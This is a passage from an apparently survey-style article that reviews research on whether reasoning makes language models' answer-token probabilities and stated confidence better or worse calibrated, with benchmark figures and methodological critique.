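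Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on longer answers, with four models, four datasets, three ways of prompting for reasoning and two ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations (57%). This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the combinations share models and questions, and the count doesn't reflect how large each change was.

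The result also depends heavily on the grading method. One of the detectors is perplexity, which is low when the model gave its own words high probability. Reasoning lowered its AUROC in 41 of 48 combinations when the researchers graded answers by matching text, but in only 23 of 48 when they compared meanings. Measured accuracy also differed. On the HaluEval dataset, ordinary step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 30% to 37% under text matching, and from 40% to 77% under the comparison of meanings. Because the two grading methods give such different results, the multiple-choice results are a better guide.

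Wang and colleagues studied the probabilities that language models assign to possible grades when they grade other texts. These distributions become narrower when the model explains itself first. The data also allow a comparison between using only the most likely grade and using the average grade, weighted by probability. The difference in accuracy measures how much the probabilities add to the answer itself.

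On the RewardBench benchmark, four judge models graded texts one at a time. Using the probability-weighted average grade instead of the most likely grade raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points when the models graded immediately and by 2.3 points when they explained first. For GPT-4o the gain shrank from 4.0 points to 2.3, and for Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for grading, from 9.2 to 0.3. Part of the benefit comes from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the preferred text in 72% of those. The smaller gains show fairly directly that the probabilities lose useful detail after an explanation. The size of the effect may not carry over to factual questions, because a grade distribution isn't a confidence in an answer.

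### Can high confidence become a sign of error?

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each with thinking on and off, using the same prompt and sampling settings, to isolate the effect of reasoning. For a wider comparison, Althoubi also tested two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training.

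The 1,171 problems came from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain competition mathematics with open answers, while GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice. Each set-up answered every problem eight times, giving 74,944 answers in total. Althoubi graded them by exact match, so an answer's length couldn't affect its grade.

The evidence is much too limited to support the claim that, in the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer log-probability predicts correctness with thinking off and error with thinking on. If the claim were true, users should put more trust in lower-probability answers when thinking is on.

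Althoubi's result comes from a formula that combines six signals into one score, with weights fitted on MATH-500, rather than from ranking answers by log-probability alone. The signals are a hidden-state probe, the entropy of the answer tokens, their log-probability, the length of the output, agreement between the eight runs and the number of hedging words. The weight on log-probability was −0.176 with thinking on and +0.129 with thinking off. Althoubi acknowledges that the sign did not reverse for the 32-billion-parameter model, where the weights were −0.379 and −0.080.

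A weight in such a formula describes what happens when log-probability rises and the other five signals stay fixed. It can be negative even if the signal is positively related to correctness. Take a linear regression with just two standardised signals, log-probability and agreement. Let $a$ be the correlation of agreement with correctness, $b$ that of log-probability with correctness, and $r$ the correlation between the two signals. The weight on log-probability is

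$$w=\frac{b-ra}{1-r^2}$$

Suppose $a=0.6$, $b=0.2$ and $r=0.5$. Then $w=(0.2-0.3)/0.75=-0.13$. Higher log-probability goes with right answers in this example, but its weight is negative because agreement more than accounts for that relationship. Something similar could easily happen in Althoubi's formula for Qwen3-8B with thinking on, where agreement has the largest weight (1.018), followed by the probe (0.776).

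Another result in the same study makes the literal reading unlikely. Althoubi also reports the AUROC for the entropy of the answer tokens, which is closely related to their log-probability, counting low entropy as high confidence. On MATH-500, where the reversal appears, this AUROC was weak but above chance, between 0.586 and 0.618, for both sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on or off.

The weights are also imprecise, and Althoubi gives no intervals for them. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B got 95.7% of its 4,000 MATH-500 answers right, leaving about 170 wrong answers, and only 25 problems had two or more wrong answers. A log-probability signal also had an AUROC 0.141 higher for this model on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, so the sign of a weight fitted on MATH-500 might not hold elsewhere.

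The change in sign may still be real, since the weight on log-probability was negative in all four set-ups with reasoning and positive in three of the four without it. Althoubi suggests that log-probability measures how firmly the trace has committed to an answer, and that firm commitment is a bad sign among wrong answers. This would fit implicit answer conditioning. But the result concerns what log-probability adds to agreement and the other signals, so it doesn't justify preferring low-probability answers.

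Averaged over the five benchmarks, the AUROC of answer-token entropy at 8 billion parameters was 0.542 with thinking on and 0.580 with it off. At 32 billion, it was 0.521 and 0.517. The signal was already poor without reasoning, so reasoning seems to do it little harm here. In the studies by Welch, Cheng and their colleagues, the signal was good without reasoning.

This is probably because Qwen3 still works through a problem at length before answering when thinking is off. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,674 tokens per problem with thinking off and 7,066 with it on. The toggle therefore compares a short trace with a long one, and most of the loss in how well answer-token probabilities indicate correctness may already occur in the short one.

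The results behind these averages also differ widely between benchmarks. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, the AUROC of answer-token entropy was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME. Unfinished runs may have raised the AIME figure. On AIME, 10% of this model's runs hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and 8% produced no answer that the grader could extract. A trace that is cut off may not have reached an answer, so its last tokens could have much higher entropy than those of a finished trace.

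### What happens when someone stops the trace early?

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, cut reasoning traces short and got a more encouraging result. They tested two open reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They set reasoning budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. When a model reached its budget, they inserted the end-of-thinking marker to make it answer. If it began to end its reasoning sooner, they inserted "Wait" to make it continue.

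The model's answer counted only if its probability exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95, and otherwise the model abstained. The researchers then scored the results as in a game show, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of $c$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it is worth

$$p-c(1-p)$$

on average, so the model should answer when $p>c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1 that means a probability above 0.5, and with a penalty of 20, above 0.952. These cut-offs would apply directly if the answer-token probability were calibrated. Since it isn't, someone has to find a good threshold by trying several.

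With a penalty of 1, using the 0.95 threshold gave both models much better scores than answering everything. When the models had to answer every question, they improved about equally with more thinking, but when they could abstain, R1-32B did much better than the other model at large thinking budgets. Under these conditions, the answer-token probability was useful for deciding when to abstain.

With only 30 problems, one problem changes accuracy by more than three percentage points, and the researchers report neither AUROC nor ECE. They do show that R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers grew with the budget. But implicit answer conditioning would also produce this increase, so we also need to know whether confidence in wrong answers stays low.

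The forced stop probably helps it stay low. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller relative of R1-32B, writes about 14,500 tokens per AIME problem when uninterrupted, so many traces will still be unfinished at 8,000 tokens, especially on the hardest problems. In terms of the entropy split, an unfinished trace has removed less of the uncertainty, so more remains at the answer. The answer's probability then partly reflects whether the model has reached a conclusion, which is a good guide to correctness on problems where quick conclusions are mostly right.

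In an invented example, a model has settled on answers to 10 of 30 problems after 4,000 tokens. It gives each of these answers a probability of 0.99, and nine are correct. It guesses on the other 20, with probabilities around 0.2, and gets two right. A threshold of 0.95 keeps only the 10 settled answers, for a score of $9-1=8$. Answering everything would score $11-19=-8$.

If the model is allowed to finish reasoning, it also answers the other 20 problems, 12 of them correctly, and again gives each answer a probability of 0.99. The threshold now keeps all 30 answers, of which 70% are right. The score rises to $21-9=12$, but the threshold no longer filters out anything. Jurayj and colleagues saw the beginning of this pattern. At the 0.95 threshold, a larger budget led to more answers but sometimes to lower accuracy among them.

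*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the explanation. The researchers wanted to save tokens by detecting when further reasoning is unnecessary. At each "Wait" in a trace, they made the model give a trial answer and measured confidence as the average probability of that answer's tokens. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, correct traces from Qwen3-4B often reached high confidence long before they ended. Confidence fluctuated more in wrong traces, which averaged over 25,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for correct ones.

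Confidence separated correct from wrong traces best in the early steps. Later, it rose in the wrong traces too, and the two groups overlapped more. The researchers conclude that late confidence is unreliable for detecting failure. This would be expected if forced stops work by interrupting the model before it has settled on an answer.

Correct traces tend to finish sooner, which complicates the comparison. The correct traces still running at a late step are probably from harder problems, where the model was less confident all along. Confidence in correct and incorrect traces could therefore overlap more at late steps partly because the easy correct traces have already finished. A better test would compare confidence in the same traces at an early stop and at their natural end.

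A model can also become confident too early. Hosseini and colleagues compared their method with DEER, an earlier method that stops a trace as soon as confidence in the trial answer passes a fixed threshold. With Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, DEER saved 42% of the reasoning tokens, and accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 94.8%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it saved 55%, but accuracy fell from 65.2% to 56.0%. In many of those cases, the model was confident in an answer that more reasoning would have corrected. The loss was smaller for the other three models they tested, at 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. So a threshold that works for one model and kind of question can fail for another.

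Some of the same researchers later tested whether the probability of an answer at a forced stop predicts its correctness (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*). They took 480 traces on AIME 2024 from Nemotron-Nano-8B, an Nvidia reasoning model, again asked for a trial answer before each "Wait", and divided these answers into equal groups by confidence. Higher-confidence answers were much more often correct, but the researchers stress that a confidence of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right.

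They also measured what the rest of the trace was worth. For a trial answer $a_t$ and the answer $a_{\mathrm{final}}$ at the end of the same trace, they define

$$U_t=\mathbf{1}[a_{\mathrm{final}}\text{ is correct}]-\mathbf{1}[a_t\text{ is correct}]$$

which is 1 if the remaining reasoning corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one and 0 otherwise. On average $U_t$ was largest at low confidence and small at high confidence. The model nevertheless went on for a median of 1,766 tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95.

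Confidence at a forced stop was even more closely related to whether the trial answer matched the model's eventual answer than to whether it was correct. So even partway through a trace, the probability mainly indicates whether the model will end up giving the same answer. It helps identify correct answers on AIME because this model's final answers there are often correct.

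## Is stated confidence better calibrated with reasoning than without it?

Stated confidence usually moves closer to a model's accuracy after the model reasons, while the answer-token probability becomes a worse guide. Stated confidence generally stays too high, though, and on obscure facts some smaller reasoning models are worse calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts. Part of the improvement comes from models getting more answers right, as it did for GPT-4o's token probabilities.

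### The evidence from 2024

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. They asked OpenAI models, including o1-preview and o1-mini, for a best guess and a confidence percentage on each question. The models consistently overstated their confidence. The larger o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) found the same order in both pairs, and also found that calibration improved with size across four Qwen2.5 models. These comparisons are between larger and smaller models, so they don't show whether reasoning improves calibration.

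SimpleQA also records how often a model declines to answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined about 1% of the questions, compared with 9.2% for o1-preview and 28.5% for o1-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise when it doesn't know the answer. But Claude 3 Haiku declined 75.3% without any long reasoning, so ordinary training can also make a model decline often. Although o1-mini declined far more often than GPT-4o-mini, it was only slightly more accurate on the questions it attempted, getting 11.3% right compared with 8.7%.

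Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, show that stated confidence can be poorly calibrated when a model doesn't reason at length. They told GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 to answer briefly and then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. On 250 questions about whether an argument is logically valid, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a score of 100, although only 62% and 66% of their answers, respectively, were right.

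On 187 questions about causation, GPT-4o's confidence score helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Its answers were right 80% of the time when it stated at least 95, and 60% of the time otherwise. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was almost the same in both groups (72% and 71%). The confidence GPT-4o expressed also depended on how it was asked. When Pawitan and Holmes asked it for fair betting odds on its causation answers, it offered even odds 55% of the time, as if it were guessing.

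### Six reasoning models and their counterparts

The most detailed evidence that reasoning improves calibration comes from Yoon and colleagues. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They paired R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ with Qwen2.5-Instruct, GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, and they compared Qwen3 with its thinking toggle on and off.

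Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain short factual questions, for which reasoning has little effect on accuracy. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. All models received the same instructions and stated their confidence using the ten bins described earlier. According to the paper, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset.

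| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 | 47.0% | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
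| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's expected calibration error is a third of Qwen2.5-Instruct's, although their accuracy differs by less than a percentage point. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 is seven points less accurate than GLM-4 but better calibrated. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain these gains. Calibration on NonambigQA is still poor, with an average gap of about 20 points or more between confidence and accuracy.

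The gains in discrimination are less certain. R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.013 above Qwen2.5-Instruct's, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.02 across resampled sets of questions. With randomly sampled tokens, which developers usually recommend for reasoning models, its AUROC is 0.767, slightly below Qwen2.5-Instruct's. Only the GLM pair shows a large improvement in AUROC.

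The count of 33 also looks a little too high. The paper lists three exceptions, all in AUROC, but its full results show a fourth on the math part of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill-Qwen has a higher ECE (0.105) than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.094). The main results for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to three decimal places on all six datasets, which is hardly possible for two different models. Without those two models, the reasoning model does better on every metric in 20 of the remaining 24 combinations.

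Qwen3 offers the cleanest comparison because the same weights are used with thinking on and off. Separate results for it are available from an experiment in which models chose a phrase such as "Highly likely" without seeing the probability each phrase stood for. With thinking on, Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.169 to 0.079 and its AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.778, while accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.2%. On NonambigQA, ECE fell from 0.370 to 0.246 at almost the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from the trace itself rather than from some other difference between two separately trained models.

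### Where the improvement is weaker

The AUROC exceptions are GLM-Z1 on both mathematical datasets and EXAONE-Deep on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tends to state 95% when the answer it worked out is among the options. When that answer is missing, it tends to pick the closest option and state 85%. They call this an unearned advantage, which seems too harsh. Failing to find one's answer among the options is a sign of error, so stated confidence should be lower when this happens. But the advantage won't carry over to questions without options.

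On the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions, R1-Distill-Qwen has a much lower ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.245 compared with 0.431), but both models' stated confidence is only slightly better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.537 and 0.522, respectively).

A rough calculation shows what changed. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE:

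$$\overline{\mathrm{conf}}=\overline{\mathrm{acc}}+\mathrm{ECE}$$

For Qwen2.5-Instruct this gives $0.333+0.431\approx0.76$, and for R1-Distill-Qwen $0.401+0.245\approx0.65$. R1-Distill-Qwen, the reasoning model, was right more often and stated lower confidence on average, and both changes reduced ECE. But it was hardly better than Qwen2.5-Instruct at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

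R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely assessed their own confidence when told to, so the researchers added a sentence to their traces that made them do it. To check whether this gave these models an unfair advantage, the researchers gave the non-reasoning models a separate turn to assess their confidence. That didn't close the gap, and GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.084 to 0.150. Removing the added assessment from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces raised its ECE only from 0.042 to 0.063. The extra prompting probably accounts for little of the gap.

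The response scale matters more. In another check, the models wrote any probability instead of choosing from ten bins, with the following results on NonambigQA.

| Pair | ECE, non-reasoning | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, non-reasoning | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 0.217 | 0.306 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct and EXAONE-Deep | 0.357 | 0.330 | 0.647 | 0.796 |
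| Qwen3, thinking off and on | 0.379 | 0.380 | 0.659 | 0.725 |

When models could state any number instead of choosing a bin, reasoning no longer improved calibration in three of the four pairs, but it improved discrimination in all of them. R1-Distill-Qwen showed nearly the opposite with bins, where reasoning improved calibration a lot and discrimination only slightly. On TriviaQA, reasoning still improved ECE in every pair, though for R1-Distill-Qwen it helped less than with bins. Someone who asks a reasoning model for a percentage may therefore get a number that separates correct from incorrect answers better than a non-reasoning model's, but is just as inflated.

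### What in the trace improves the number?

Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call slow thinking, which includes considering alternatives, checking and backtracking. They tested this explanation in three ways.

They first cut each trace after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its tokens, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each point. They used the two factual datasets, where stopping early barely changes accuracy. For reasoning models, calibration and discrimination mostly improved steadily as the trace went on. Non-reasoning models usually showed no clear trend, and their Brier score on NonambigQA was best before any reasoning.

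With no reasoning trace, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.150 and an AUROC of 0.689 on TriviaQA, which is worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct on both. Its advantage appeared only once it reasoned, so its training did not make it generally better at stating confidence. But answering without reasoning is unfamiliar to a model trained always to reason, so some of the early improvement may come from returning to a familiar situation. Reasoning for longer than the model normally would didn't reliably help further.

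The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rewrite R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, either removing expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe" or keeping only the steps that directly supported the final answer. After these edits, they had R1-Distill-Qwen state its confidence again.

| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
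| Without expressions of uncertainty | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning trace makes calibration about as poor as having no trace. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this part of the trace has the greatest effect, but their example suggests that the edit also removes expressions of uncertainty. When the question is which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant, the original trace contains Denmark as a proposed answer, Sweden and Norway as alternatives, and several statements of uncertainty. The edited trace is four sentences long and contains no alternatives or doubts. Removing expressions of uncertainty alone raises expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.109, so the additional effect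 of removing alternatives may be roughly the further increase from 0.109 to 0.161.

The rise in AUROC after removing expressions of uncertainty is surprising. On TriviaQA, the model then stated 95% or 65% confidence in almost every case, and most of its answers at 95% were right. This suggests that the doubts in its traces lower its confidence but are not especially common in wrong answers. The editor, GPT-4.1, may also have influenced the result. It can often answer trivia questions correctly, so it could have inadvertently made correct traces sound firmer than wrong ones.

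The last test gave non-reasoning models three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces as examples to imitate. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for all three models on both factual datasets. GLM-4 gained most. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.150 when it assessed its confidence in a separate turn and 0.029 with the examples, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. For Qwen2.5-Instruct, ECE fell only from 0.135 to 0.091. Better stated confidence therefore doesn't require special training. The test doesn't show which feature of the traces helps, because a model that imitates them can copy both the doubtful tone and the search for alternatives.

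### Better on hard problems, less so on obscure facts

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested some of the same models and reached a more mixed conclusion. They compared ordinary instruction-trained models with two kinds of reasoning model. R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's reasoning traces. Skywork-OR1 (the OR1-Preview of the previous study) was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. Each model gave its confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100.

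| Model | AIME ECE | GPQA Diamond ECE | LiveBench ECE | SimpleQA ECE | FreshQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.152 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.074 | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.389 | 0.515 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.324 | 0.299 |

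ECE falls sharply on the first three benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Much of the drop comes from the reasoning models getting more answers right. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 39% for Qwen2.5-32B to 63% for R1-Distill-Qwen and 64% for Skywork-OR1, while average confidence, calculated by adding accuracy and ECE, changed little (about 81%, 84% and 81%, respectively).

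But accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because stated confidence also became much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on GPQA Diamond and AIME. AUROC on GPQA Diamond rose from 0.603 to 0.798 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.790 for Skywork-OR1. On AIME, it rose from 0.695 to 0.813 and 0.928, respectively.

Relative to chance, confidence identified wrong answers on AIME better for the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen than for Qwen2.5-32B. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong answers was nevertheless lower for R1-Distill-Qwen, at 0.753 compared with 0.959, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that errors became harder to separate by confidence. But this measure depends on how common errors are. A random score would get about 0.90 for Qwen2.5-32B, which was wrong 90% of the time, and about 0.34 for R1-Distill-Qwen.

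On the two factual benchmarks, the smaller reasoning models were no better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts. R1-Distill-Qwen was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B on both, and Skywork-OR1 only matched it. The pattern was much the same for the 14-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger, was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on both benchmarks, so the problem may be limited to small models or to particular training methods.

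The smaller reasoning models also declined far fewer questions. Across the two factual benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492, R1-Distill-Qwen 76 and Skywork-OR1 63. This affects ECE because Zeng and colleagues calculate it only from attempted answers, so they also compared the models on the questions that all three attempted. Each model's accuracy was about 17%, and ECE was 0.591 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.640 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.600 for Skywork-OR1. The reasoning models were still no better calibrated, but the difference was smaller than it was across all attempted answers.

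On the questions that Qwen2.5-32B declined, R1-Distill-Qwen got 3.7% of its attempts right, with an ECE of 0.717, so its average stated confidence must have been about 75%. The non-reasoning model's refusals were a much better signal here than the reasoning model's stated confidence. But o1 declined more often than GPT-4o, so reasoning doesn't always make a model less willing to say it doesn't know.

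Yoon's and Zeng's teams disagree about factual questions, although they tested three of the same models. One likely reason is that Zeng's questions were harder. These models got about half to three-quarters of Yoon's factual questions right, but only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA and 35% to 36% of FreshQA. Another is the response scale, since Zeng's models gave their confidence as a percentage. When Yoon's team let models choose a number freely, R1-Distill-Qwen wasn't better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct on NonambigQA either.

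Asking for confidence in a separate turn after the answer could affect calibration as much as reasoning does. It cut Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME from 0.752 to 0.289, close to the 0.240 that R1-Distill-Qwen got with the usual prompt. On SimpleQA, the same change raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE from 0.324 to 0.551, which is worse than the 0.500 that DeepSeek-V3 got when asked in a separate turn. The prompt can therefore change whether a reasoning model appears better or worse calibrated than a non-reasoning one.

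### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

Most of the models in these two studies are small by current standards. For frontier models, the best-known public record is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe it as a response to older benchmarks on which models already score above 90%. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points:

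$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is at least as large as ECE on the same bins.

In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, looked into a sudden drop in this error.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
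|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

The last column gives the result of replacing each stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. Stated confidence did much worse than the random numbers for three of the models and about as well for o3. o3 had become less overconfident on average, but its stated values were spread almost evenly over the whole range and had no clear relationship with accuracy.

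o3 was also too cautious on easy questions. On GSM8k, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, it was right 96.7% of the time but stated an average confidence of 84%, for an error of 24. Asking it to explain its confidence score cut the error to 9, although it still didn't give an explanation. Its average confidence was lower on the harder benchmark, so its stated confidence did vary with difficulty at that coarse level.

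By December 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answered 54.8% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39. The second most accurate answered 46.5% correctly and had an error of 20, the lowest on the leaderboard. The third was almost as accurate as the second but had an error of 51. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking and GPT-5 Pro, had errors of 46 and 49.

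Adding accuracy and calibration error again gives a rough average confidence, which is within three points of the true average for the four OpenAI models in the table. The estimate is about 94% for the most accurate model, 67% for the second and 97% for the third. So the most accurate model's calibration error is less than half of o1's mainly because it gets far more answers right, while the second model also states much lower confidence.

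Random confidence is again a useful comparison. If accuracy is $a$ at every level of confidence, and confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\bigl(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)^2}$$

At accuracies near 50%, this is about 29 points. The formula gives 41 for o3, where Han and colleagues calculated 36, so it probably overestimates slightly. The most accurate model's error of 39 is still clearly worse than random numbers would give, and the second model's 20 is probably better. Confidence with an error above the random level might still be useful for ranking answers, but the leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, which would measure this.

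These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning either. On the leaderboard, o1 has the same error, 83, as Llama 4 Maverick, which doesn't reason at length. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, which would make a model look more overconfident than it is. According to the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 investigation by FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

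### Which channel is better for the same answer?

Few studies have scored both a written confidence and the answer-token probability on the same answers after long reasoning. Yoon's and Zeng's teams measured stated confidence, while Fu and colleagues measured token probabilities on different models and questions. Welch and colleagues come closest, but they compared answer-token probabilities with a self-reported confidence that isn't a number the model writes.

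For short answers without long reasoning, direct comparisons disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is better. Tian and colleagues found an advantage for stated confidence, but it varied by model. Claude 2's stated confidence was consistently better calibrated than its estimated probabilities, while Claude 1 was less able than the GPT models to state well-calibrated confidence. Pawitan and Holmes found token probability more useful on the logic questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo stated a confidence of 100 every time, so their scores couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Their token probabilities were also too high, but higher probabilities went with higher accuracy.

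Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show why such comparisons can disagree. They tested five open models on four question-answering datasets (20 combinations). Each model wrote a short answer, then stated the probability that the answer was right. Kim and Kang also scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They measured this score with different text before the answer, while keeping the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed.

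One version gave the model only the question. Another gave it the full prompt that had produced the answer, including the request for a guess and a probability.

| Signal | Average value | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score after the question alone | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the first token score but a lower one than the second. Switching between the token scores changed whether stated confidence or the token score had the higher AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the 95% intervals supported both results. The two token scores have the same average ECE, but the first is mostly too low and the second too high. Switching between them also changed which measure had the better ECE in 8 combinations.

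Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Moving the label "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply changed the gap in AUROC between the channels by only 0.019. Adding an instruction to give just a short guess changed it by 0.172, although that prompt didn't mention confidence. A paper that reports only whether its prompt asked for confidence therefore omits other wording that can substantially change the gap.

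Stated confidence has similar weaknesses. Kim and Kang supplied the answer and had the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the model gave the dataset's standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative name on the dataset's list of correct answers. Across all the datasets, it gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of these pairs it gave the wrong answer the higher number.

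In all of these tests, the model answered without reasoning first, and Kim and Kang list reasoning among the conditions that remain to be tested. A reasoning trace changes the text before the answer far more than any of their prompts did. When a model must decide whether to give an answer, they recommend measuring the token probability in the prompt that produced that answer. For a reasoning model, that means measuring it after the trace, where it is usually close to 1.

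Stated confidence may well be a better signal than answer-token probabilities after a model reasons at length. Reasoning lowered the ranking quality of answer-token probabilities in every combination that Welch and colleagues tested, while the AUROC of stated confidence held steady or improved in most of the combinations that Yoon tested. But the two studies used different models and different kinds of question. A direct test would take both signals from the same run, for the same answer with the same grade, and report both AUROC and ECE.

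## Does thinking longer keep improving stated confidence?

Stated confidence is usually better calibrated after some reasoning than after none, but further thinking doesn't reliably improve it. On most tasks, more thinking seems to raise a model's confidence whether or not it raises accuracy. Calibration therefore tends to improve on problems the model can solve with more work and get worse on questions about facts it never learned.

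### Longer traces on harder questions, or on the same question

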